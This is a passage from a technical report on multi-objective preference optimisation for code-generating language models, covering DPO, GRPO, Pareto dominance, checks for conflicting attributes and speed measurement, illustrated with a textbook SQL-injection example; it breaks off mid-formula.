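# Multi-objective preference optimisation for code speed, readability and safety

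## What is being optimised, and the terms needed

Multi-objective preference optimisation trains a language model towards several qualities at once, when improving one may worsen another. For a model that writes code, the qualities are usually that a program does its job, runs fast, is easy to read and resists attack. The subject combines two older ones, the training of language models on judgements about which of two outputs is better, and multi-objective optimisation, which is the mathematics of choosing between options scored on several scales when there is no agreed way to weigh one scale against another.

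### One task, five programs

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that takes a name typed into a search box, fetches the matching customer records from a database and returns them without duplicates. The model writes five different versions of the function, and all five pass the tests.

| Program | How it works | Speed | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One dense statement that does everything in a single pass | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1 |
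| B | An ordinary loop, with a few opaque names and an avoidable second pass | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| C | Small, well-named functions that compare each record with every other | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 |
| D | The same slow comparison as C, in muddled code | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| E | A short query that leaves the deduplication to the database, with the user's text pasted into it | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

The scores are illustrative and run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. A security score of 1 means the program has no exploitable weakness, and 0 means it has at least one.

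Program E has the best speed score but also the worst flaw. It builds its database command by joining strings: `"SELECT DISTINCT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`. In an attack called SQL injection, a user can type `' OR '1'='1` into the search box, which makes the condition true for every row and returns the whole customer table. The other four programs send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. Both designs return the same results for ordinary names, so tests that search only for such names don't reveal the flaw.

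Models can write code that works but is insecure or slow. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and ran thirteen current models on shared benchmarks. On SusVibes, whose tasks come from real code repositories, the best agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. More capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites results for an older model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was asked to speed up existing software. Its patches were correct 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that experts had achieved.

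### The attributes

In this report, an attribute is a quality of a program that training is meant to improve. A measure scores an attribute, and can be a test suite, a timer, a static analyser (a tool that looks for defects without running the code) or a trained model. The usual starting point for naming attributes is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). The standard divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Most of these make little sense for a single function, but four parts of the standard matter for code generation.

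Correctness is the ability to give intended users accurate results. Speed falls under performance efficiency, specifically "time behaviour", which is whether response time and throughput meet the requirements. Security is the ability to protect data from unauthorised people and defend against malicious attacks. Readability has no entry of its own. The closest entries are maintainability, which is how easily maintainers can modify a product, and two of its components, which cover how easily they can diagnose the code and find the part to change, and how safely they can then change it. Kadam translates these into source code features such as naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation.

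In the standard, "safety" means avoiding states that endanger life, health, property or the environment, as when a traffic light switches to blinking red after a fault. Researchers who write about safe code generation mostly mean security, which is the attribute in the table.

The table has no column for correctness because all five programs pass, and because most researchers treat correctness as a requirement. Kadam calls it "a control variable, not a target", because a technique that speeds code up by breaking it has not improved the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, likewise advises against any scoring rule that lets a good result elsewhere make up for failed tests.

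Practice varies more than the advice does. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a score for function to a score for security, so a high score on one can in principle offset a low score on the other. It also gives partial credit to programs that run but fail some tests. The reason for partial credit is that a weak model may pass no tests, and an all-or-nothing rule would then give it nothing to learn from.

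### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Pretraining produces a model that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given a prompt $x$, the model writes a program $y$ one token at a time. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole program, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. This distribution over programs is called the policy. All the training methods below change $\theta$ to make some programs more likely and others less likely.

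Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The trainer collects prompts and good programs, then adjusts the model to make those programs more probable by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ for each prompt $x$ and good program $y^+$. The method is stable and simple, but *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni et al., 2025) points out that the data contain no bad programs, so the model isn't trained to distinguish better programs from worse ones.

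A preference pair is two programs for the same prompt, with a label marking one as better. For essays or conversation, the labels usually come from people. For code, labels can often come from measurement, such as running both programs and marking the faster one. Yin and colleagues similarly built six sets of pairs from APPS, a collection of programming problems, covering correctness, security, code smells (patterns that suggest poor design), efficiency, complexity and conciseness. Which program is labelled better depends on the attribute being compared. In the table, A is faster than C but less readable.

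The older way to use such pairs is to train a second model on them, the reward model, which gives each program a number. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and E a reward of 1, it predicts that a judge will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

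$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that distance is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for programs similar to its training data. Without it, the policy can drift towards outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or converge on a single high-scoring answer.

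Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The problem above has a known exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible program and is far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and the pairs. Let $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has so far changed the probability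 of program $y$. With $y_w$ as the preferred program and $y_l$ as the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a pair with B preferred to D, the policy starts equal to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training then doubles the probability of B and halves that of D, with $\beta = 1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $\log 4$, the implied probability of preferring B rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same shift raises the implied probability only to 0.53, so training keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of the two programs. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy move further from the reference. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly also count for more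 in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO controls only the relative probability of the two programs in a pair. Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible programs, where the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only pair prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the loss to zero, although the preferred program has become less likely and most of the probability is now on the third program, which was not in the pair. In their runs on small code models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred programs both fell during DPO. They argue that this harms correctness, where a program known to pass is already as good as it can be, but may help with efficiency, where a better program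 than the labelled one may exist.

### Learning from test results

Code has an advantage over most text here because a computer can check it. Chambon and colleagues describe the now standard method of training for correctness, in which the model generates a program, the trainer runs it against hidden tests, and the model receives a reward if the program passes. The model learns from programs it has just written, whereas basic DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

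A raw reward says little by itself, since passing an easy problem is no achievement. Training needs to know how much better a program did than expected, a quantity known as the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method, estimates the expected reward with a further model, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers. A scorer gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The trainer subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

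$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ then receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average, over all tokens, of

$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

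An answer's tokens become more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping removes any incentive to move $\rho$ outside a narrow band in a single round, and the last term again keeps the policy near the reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

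Let the five programs form a group. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, all five earn 1, the mean is 1, every deviation from it is zero, and the group gives the policy no reason to favour one program over another. Correctness alone cannot separate them. Now let the reward be the speed score. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation about 0.32, which gives these advantages:

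| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as the reward | +1.08 | −0.19 | −0.98 | −1.14 | +1.24 |
| Readability as the reward | −1.33 | −0.14 | +1.75 | −0.38 | +0.09 |

Training on speed most strongly encourages E, the program with the security hole. Training on readability instead reverses which of A and C is encouraged and which is discouraged. To use both rewards, the trainer must combine them at some stage, and adding them before normalising can give quite different programs the same advantage.

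Adding a speed term to a reward for passing tests is also not enough. Chambon and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if the generated program is correct and ranks among the fastest 30% of human solutions. Rewarding shorter average runtime as well as correctness raised the share of problems solved on this measure by only 0.6 percentage points. Their full method, with larger test inputs, steadier timing and a reward designed to protect correctness, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's share from 13.7% to 30.9%.

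### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some options in the table can be compared without deciding which attribute matters most. Program B is faster than D, easier to read and equally secure, so nobody who cares about these three attributes has a reason to choose D. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. B therefore dominates D, as does C, which is slightly faster than D and much more readable. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for losses, with the inequalities reversed because lower is better.

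No program dominates any of the remaining four, A, B, C and E. A is faster than B and C but harder to read. C is the most readable, and B falls between A and C. E is faster and more readable than A and B but less secure. These four programs form the Pareto front, which is the set of undominated options.

The front depends on what one measures. Without the security column, E dominates A, B and D, leaving only C and E on the front. A team that measured speed and readability but never scanned for weaknesses would think E was excellent and see little reason to choose A or B. E stays on the front even with the security column, because dominance only compares programs and sets no minimum score. Excluding E requires a separate decision that no amount of speed makes up for an injectable query.

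### The general problem

Training chooses a policy, and a policy writes many programs. With one reward $r_i$ for each of $m$ attributes, the natural score of a policy on attribute $i$ is its average reward, $J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)]$, over the prompts in the training set and the programs that the policy writes for them. The problem is then to solve

$$\max_\theta \; \big(J_1(\theta),\, J_2(\theta),\, \dots,\, J_m(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \delta,$$

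where $\delta$ is the distance from the reference model that the trainer will accept; a penalty with a coefficient $\beta$, as in the formulas above, does the same work. A list of numbers has no single maximum. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) therefore takes as its goal a Pareto optimal policy, one that no other policy dominates.

Comparing policies instead of individual programs can change which options are dominated. A policy that always writes B scores 0.55 on speed and 0.55 on readability. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.625 on both, with the same security, so it dominates the first policy. For the same reason, no weighted sum of speed and readability ranks B first. Averages are convenient for training, but a user may instead want a single program that is both tolerably fast and tolerably readable, which only the first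 policy provides.

There are three broad approaches to optimising several attributes at once. Weighting multiplies each attribute's score by a chosen factor and adds the results into one number, as *SecureCodeRL* does with $R = \alpha R_{\text{func}} + \beta R_{\text{sec}}$, where the security term comes from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. Constrained methods maximise one primary attribute while keeping the others above a set threshold, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does. Pareto methods look for policies that can't be improved on one attribute without getting worse on another, or for a range of such policies from which someone can choose later.

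The families overlap. Lagrangian relaxation, a common way to enforce a constraint, raises a weight whenever the policy breaks the constraint. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it with plain weighted sums as a way to reduce several rewards to a single number.

Research on code has usually combined objectives by weighting them. Masud and colleagues, whose survey runs to December 2025, found that fixed weighted sums were common, that constraints were mostly implicit in how researchers filtered their data, and that no work took the Pareto front into account when combining rewards. The front has since begun to appear in results. *CorrGRPO* (2026) trains on seven rewards together and plots correctness against efficiency. Its 7-billion-parameter model solves 24.12% of problems at the first attempt, while its 0.5-billion-parameter model has the highest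 efficiency, with 67.86% of eligible programs running faster than the reference solution. Because those two points come from models of different sizes, the curve through them does not show the trade-offs available to a single model.

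## Finding out which attributes conflict

Two attributes conflict when a model can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Checking for conflicts before training is useful because developers who find none can combine the rewards with a much simpler method.

Researchers have rarely checked which attributes conflict. Kadam found that only 70 of 628 studies measured any attribute besides the one they set out to improve. The habit of focusing on one attribute predates language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Benchmarks for Automated Improvement of Software's Non-Functional Properties* (Blot and Petke, 2022) reviewed 386 papers on automatically improving running time, memory use and similar properties, and found that only 5% tried to improve several together.

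### Three causes of an apparent conflict

If a model's faster programs tend to score worse on another attribute, the tradeoff may be inherent, the model may be unable to write programs that do well on both, or the measure may be wrong.

An inherent conflict would remain even for a perfect programmer. This C code checks an index before reading from an array:

```c
if (i < 0 || i >= n) return -1;   // refuses to read outside the array
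total += a[i];
```

A runtime check on memory access prevents an error that an attacker could exploit, but it takes a little time whenever it runs. A compiler can sometimes prove that a check is unnecessary and delete it. Making code faster can also make it harder to read. A programmer who unrolls a loop by hand writes out several iterations in a row, so the processor does less work to manage the loop, but there is more code to read.

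Speed and safety conflict when code stores passwords, because a slower hash makes stolen passwords slower to guess. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that shows users the alternatives a model considered. In its main example, the model hashes a password with one pass of SHA-256, and an alternative is PBKDF2 with 100,000 rounds, which someone who steals the database has to repeat for every guess. Training cannot remove this kind of conflict, so somebody has to decide how much speed to give up for the protection.

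A conflict can also come from the model's limited ability. Here are three ways to remove duplicates from a list of database rows:

```python
# slow, correct
out = []
for r in rows:
    if r not in out:
        out.append(r)

# fast, wrong: misses duplicates that are not next to each other
out = [r for i, r in enumerate(rows) if i == 0 or r != rows[i-1]]

# fast, correct
out = list(dict.fromkeys(rows))
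```

If a model can write only the first two, its speed and correctness scores will conflict, even though the third version is both fast and correct. Real agents make such mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 speed fixes by coding agents that maintainers had accepted. Fourteen changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover, and nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. The remedy is more training or better training examples. Lowering the priority of speed would be a mistake here, because it would mean accepting slow code when a fast, correct version exists.

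The remaining cause is a flawed measure. Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Code Optimization*, illustrate optimisation with two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to n. With comments added to the slow one, they look like this:

```python
total = 0                    # start at zero
for i in range(1, n + 1):    # go through the numbers
    total += i               # add each number

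total = n * (n + 1) // 2
```

A readability score based on the share of lines with comments gives 1 to the loop, which has a comment on every line, and 0 to the formula, which has none. The formula is much faster for large n, so speed and readability seem to conflict, but the comments only repeat what the code already says. The trainer needs a better measure before training starts, or the model will learn to write pointless comments. Kadam reports a real disagreement between two measures, which means that at least one of them was measuring something other than quality. When models revised their code in response to a static analyser, the analyser found fewer issues, but a judge model rated the revised code lower for every model tested.

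### Speed against readability

Speeding up real software usually changes its structure very little. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 speed-related pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents and 1,130 by people, all from open-source projects. In the 2,029 where they could compare the code before and after, the median change made the affected files 1.70% longer for agents and 0.87% longer for people. The median change in cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, was near zero and didn't differ between the groups.

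Agents' changes to network and database code lengthened files more than is typical, by a median of 2.74%, and a minority of agents' changes added far more. Length and path counts also leave out much of what makes code readable, such as good names. Peng and colleagues didn't run the code, so some of these changes may not have made it faster.

Evidence on the reverse effect, how tidying code changes its performance, is mixed. Wang, Li and Tan (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*, measured energy use in Java. In their controlled tests, energy use tracked running time fairly well. Replacing a plain loop with a chain of named operations (filter, map, collect), a style that many programmers find easier to read, increased energy use by between 12% and 27%, depending on the length of the list.

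Most rewrites were less one-sided. Wang and colleagues tested 64 of them under six workloads each. Energy use rose significantly in 113 of the 384 comparisons, fell in 86 and showed no significant change in 185. Ten rewrites used more energy at one input size and less at another, so the direction of a conflict can depend on the test inputs. In 481 real tidying changes from GitHub projects, energy use rose in 15, fell in 21 and didn't change significantly in the rest. However, the workload for these changes was each project's own test suite, which may put little strain on the code because it was written to catch bugs.

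Pushing a model towards readability can also reduce correctness. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) describes steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to make its code more readable. Correctness fell as the steering grew stronger, although two 14-billion-parameter models lost less than 1% with well-chosen settings. Readable code is not inherently less correct, so the drop more likely occurs because strong steering disrupts the model.

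Some changes improve two attributes at once. Removing a repeated calculation or a duplicated database query makes a program faster and often shorter. Maintainability and readability, which are similar, also tend to improve together. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025), 45 people compared 51 methods with versions in which a model had fixed a maintainability issue. They found the fixed version more readable in 35 cases and the original more readable in 7.

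### Security against speed

Password hashing and bounds checks show that security can slow code down, but it is much less clear how much it slows ordinary generated code. The most direct measurements come from Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*. They gave three models 300 real software issues and kept the 17 that all three had solved. Each model then rewrote each of its patches four times, with instructions to improve maintainability, security, running time or memory use.

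Nine of the twelve working security rewrites by one model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, ran faster than the originals and three ran slower, the opposite of what we would expect if security conflicted with speed. But this probably reflects the timing more than the code. On one issue in the web framework Django, the three models' original patches took 7.6, 10.9 and 7.0 seconds to test, while every working rewrite by every model took between 5.6 and 6.0 seconds, whichever attribute the model was trying to improve. A less busy test machine would explain that pattern better than eleven equally good rewrites.

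The memory figures look doubtful for the same reason. When GPT-4o rewrote its patches for speed, memory use was between 168 and 223 MB on all ten issues it still solved, against roughly 20 MB for most of its other rewrites. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between speed and memory. A similar jump on ten different issues looks more like a change in how the tests ran, in which case the conflict is a measurement error. The security measure had a different weakness, because the analyser found no security problems in most of the original patches, which left little to improve.

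The same experiment shows a clearer conflict between security and correctness. Of GPT-4o's 17 working patches, only 2 still worked after it rewrote them for security, compared with 10 after it rewrote them for speed. The model's limited ability probably explains much of this, since many rewrites failed only because it got the patch format wrong.

Models also struggle to repair their own insecure code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a study by Chong and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's code often lacked bounds checks. When they asked the model to fix its own bugs, it often introduced new vulnerabilities or made the code more complex. Some of the extra complexity may be inherent in the fix, since a bounds check adds a path through the code, but the new vulnerabilities are not.

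### What programmers prefer

Where a conflict is inherent, the next step is to ask programmers what they would give up. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 25 software engineers how they balance readability against computing resources. The five possible answers ranged from always sacrificing computing resources for readable code to always doing the reverse. The engineers also confirmed that company and project requirements influence such choices, which makes it harder to find one correct exchange rate between speed and readability.

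A second group of 73 people, with computer science degrees and experience in software engineering, rated 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity, computational complexity (how time and memory use grow with the input) or readability. Three people rated each pair on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for one program) to 5 (a strong preference for the other), with no neutral option.

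Two people rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, close to the 1.94 expected if both had picked at random from the six possible ratings, each equally likely.

| Difference within the pair | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Readability | 1.49 |
| Computational complexity | 1.67 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Commenting | 1.93 |

The experts' ratings of commenting agreed about as much as random ratings would. A readability score that rewards comments therefore builds in a preference that experts don't agree on.

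Language models did not reproduce the experts' preferences. Mokhova and colleagues had five models rate the same pairs. GPT-5 mini's ratings had the spread closest to the experts', but on individual pairs they were 1.85 points from the experts' average. Qwen3-Coder-30B was closer on individual pairs, at 1.25 points. This smaller gap does not show that Qwen3-Coder-30B agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other, because the distance to an average of three people is usually smaller than the distance between two of them.

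The models' choices were also inconsistent. Thirteen models chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between the matching programs. GPT-5 mini made the same choice both times in only 25% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, whereas random choice would give 50%. Qwen3-8B reached 90%, but only because it favoured a position, and it kept choosing the same letter when the researchers swapped the options. Newer models may do better, but a trainer planning to use a model to judge readability should run the swap test first.

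The ratings are limited evidence of conflicts between attributes. Mokhova and colleagues chose readability pairs in which the more readable program was also the less complex one, so raters of those pairs never had to choose between readability and simplicity. Raters also mixed attributes together. For example, one expert comparing two algorithms on computational complexity was willing to accept the more complex one because its comments were more precise.

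### A check to run before training

Published results can suggest where to look, but whether attributes conflict depends on the model, the tasks and the measures. A trainer can check directly:

1. Choose tasks similar to those the model will face, and sample perhaps 30 programs for each from the model about to be trained.
2. Run the tests and set the failures aside, but keep count of them. To see whether speed costs correctness, ask for fast code in a second batch and compare the pass rates.
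3. Score every passing program on every attribute, and repeat the timings.
4. Within each task, compute the correlation between each pair of attributes.
5. Within each task, count the undominated programs.
6. Where two attributes conflict, look for the cause.

For $n$ programs with speed scores $s_i$ and readability scores $t_i$, whose means are $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(t_i-\bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2 \,\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}.$$

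The correlation runs from −1, when the two scores move in exactly opposite directions, to +1, when they move together. For the five customer-search programs, the top of the fraction is −0.1715 and the two sums below it are 0.497 and 0.223, so the correlation between speed and readability is about −0.52. That suggests a conflict but doesn't establish one, because with only five programs a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. With 30 programs, the threshold falls to about ±0.36.

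Poor programs can hide a conflict among good ones. If the model had also written three secure versions that scored only 0.05 on both speed and readability, the correlation would have changed from −0.52 to +0.43. The choice between A, B, C and E would have stayed the same, because all three new programs are dominated. The check therefore also counts undominated programs.

The count of undominated programs also needs a baseline, which is the number expected if the attributes are unrelated. For two unrelated attributes with no tied scores, this is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$, or about 4 for 30 programs. A count near 1 means a single program is best at nearly everything, while a count well above 4 suggests a conflict. The baseline rises with more attributes, reaching about 9 of 30 for three unrelated ones. In the example, only C and E are undominated on speed and readability alone,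 compared with 2.3 expected by chance.

To find the cause, the trainer can score the same programs with a different measure, strip out the comments, or time the programs on larger inputs. If the conflict disappears, the measure probably caused it. If the conflict remains, the trainer can take many more samples, or ask a stronger model or a good programmer for a solution that scores well on both attributes. If one turns up, the limit was the model's ability. Otherwise, an inherent conflict is more likely, though not proven.

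The example programs show why this step matters. Speed and security have a correlation of −0.62, but only because of program E. Without E, all the security scores are equal and the correlation is undefined. E is fast because it lets the database remove the duplicates, and pasting in the user's text doesn't add to its speed. The model in the example didn't write a version that uses the query `SELECT DISTINCT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?` and sends the name separately. That version should be about as fast and readable as E, without the security flaw. If its speed and readability scores matched E's, it would dominate A, B, D and E.

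### Why pooling tasks misleads

Combining the programs for all the tasks in one calculation can hide a real conflict between attributes or show one that doesn't exist, as in this example with two tasks and two programs for each. Each bracket gives a program's speed and then its readability.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Correlation within each task | Correlation when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict | (0.95, 0.80), (0.80, 0.95) | (0.25, 0.10), (0.10, 0.25) | −1 | +0.91 |
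| Invented conflict | (0.80, 0.10), (0.95, 0.25) | (0.10, 0.80), (0.25, 0.95) | +1 | −0.91 |

In the top row, Task 1 is easy and Task 2 is hard, so programs for Task 1 score better on every attribute. When the tasks are pooled, that difference hides the trade-off within each task. In the bottom row, Task 1 might be a numerical routine, which is always fast and dense, and Task 2 a report formatter, which is always slow and clear. Within each task, however, the faster program is also the more readable one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

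Real scores do vary with the tasks. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that models' code was slightly more readable than people's, and that the advantage was clearer in one collection of tasks than in another. Pooling models causes the same problem. In Kadam's comparison of models, maintainability and security both rise with capability, but that doesn't show whether a single model has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

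Correlations within tasks also match the comparisons made in training, since GRPO and preference pairs both compare programs for the same prompt. A trainer should report the median correlation across tasks and how widely it varies. They should also report how many tasks had every program tied on an attribute, which leaves the correlation undefined.

### Minimums, trades and who decides

After the check, someone has to decide which attributes must meet a minimum and which ones training may trade against each other. For the customer search, a sensible minimum for correctness is passing every test. A sensible minimum for security is having no known exploitable weakness, which rules out E. Speed and readability can then be traded against each other, perhaps with a limit on each, such as the longest response time that users will tolerate. These decisions affect the method, because enforcing a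 minimum requires a gate or a constraint, whereas trade-offs require weights or a set of Pareto compromises.

Who should decide depends on who is harmed. The team that maintains the code has to deal with programs that are unreadable or slow, and the engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed thought that such choices depend on the project. Both are good reasons to leave the balance between speed and readability to the team or the user. An injectable query mostly harms the customers whose records leak, and they have no say in how the code is written. The organisation that trains or deploys the model is better placed to set a minimum standard for safety, and an individual user shouldn't be able to lower it for speed.

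Users can still make some security decisions well if those decisions are visible to them. Anaya González and colleagues gave 18 people four programming tasks chosen to elicit insecure code from a model. Most participants had little security training, but they produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with an assistant that highlighted important choices and explained the alternatives than with an ordinary one.

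## Measuring speed, readability and security

Setting a minimum for security, or trading speed against readability, requires a score for each attribute, and training requires scores for many programs. Chambon and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model learns from 320,000 to 480,000 programs in one training run. A measure therefore has to use little compute as well as be accurate, and the model will also learn from the measure's errors.

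### Speed

The most direct measure of speed is wall-clock time, the time between starting a program and getting its answer. Users care about this number, but it also depends on whatever else the machine is doing. Chambon and colleagues model the measured time as

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{true}}\,(1 + \epsilon_{\text{prop}}) + \epsilon_{\text{fixed}}.$$

The proportional error $\epsilon_{\text{prop}}$ grows with the running time, as when a busy processor slows everything by 5%. The fixed error $\epsilon_{\text{fixed}}$ is a delay of similar size however long the program runs, such as a wait for the operating system to schedule it. If two programs take 80 and 96 milliseconds, a 30-millisecond delay in the faster one reverses their order. On an input 25 times as demanding, they might take 2 and 2.4 seconds, and the same delay wouldn't change their order.

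Programming-contest tests are mostly short. Chambon and colleagues started from DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of 12,275 problems with human solutions. The original tests for the problems they eventually trained on took an average of 0.088 seconds, so delays of tens of milliseconds could determine which program looked faster.

Running programs in a local sandbox adds more noise to speed measurements. Training for correctness often uses such a sandbox, which runs programs on the same machines that train the model, where they compete for processor time and memory. Chambon and colleagues re-ran unchanged programs in a local sandbox 425 times across 23 problems, each time ranking them by speed against human solutions. On average, a program's best and worst percentiles were 41.2 points apart, enough to move a program from the fastest third to the slowest. They also tried four formulas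 for predicting times on isolated machines from local times, and all four did worse than guessing the average.

The first of their remedy's four parts is to use larger inputs. Program C, which compares each customer record with every other, needs only 190 comparisons for 20 records but about 5 billion for 100,000, so its weakness shows up only with large inputs. A language model wrote programs to generate these inputs, and trusted human solutions supplied the expected outputs. The new tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 1% took more than 3.7 seconds.

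Some problems still had tests that all took about the same time, so Chambon and colleagues kept a problem only if the middle half of its test times spanned at least 30% of the median. This left 1,302 of the 2,723 problems that had passed their other checks. They call the cleaned collection DMC-Optim. Halfway through training with a reward based on speed rankings, a model trained on the selected problems wrote correct programs in the fastest 30% on 16.1% of attempts, compared with 9.1% for a model trained on rejected problems.

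The second part is isolated execution, in which a separate group of machines runs each program with its own processor cores, 1 GB of memory and a 10-second time limit. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of a program's percentile was 2.1 points, compared with 11 in the local sandbox. All seven training runs that used local execution for the larger tests crashed less than a third of the way through, because the tests used up memory that the training needed.

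The third part is calibration. The human solutions' times come from storage, and the execution service changes as its operators replace hardware and software. Chambon and colleagues re-ran the human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times and fitted a line:

$$d_{\text{now}} = 0.631\,d_{\text{stored}} + 0.053\ \text{seconds}.$$

The line converts a stored time of 0.1 seconds to 0.116 seconds, and one of 5 seconds to 3.2 seconds. Short tests had become slower and long ones faster, so no single multiplier could correct both. Applying the line raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh rankings from 0.54 to 0.96.

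Even so, strict speed scores depend heavily on calibration. Lowering the constant in this formula by about 15 milliseconds, roughly the difference between two calibrations, cut one model's share of correct programs in the fastest 10% from 38.8% to 1.2%. The models kept their order, so such scores can be used to compare models under the same calibration, but their absolute values mean little.

The fourth part is ranking. For each test $t$, the trainer inserts the new program $y$ among the human solutions and computes its percentile,

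$$p_t(y) = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{rank}_t(y) - 1}{n_t - 1},$$

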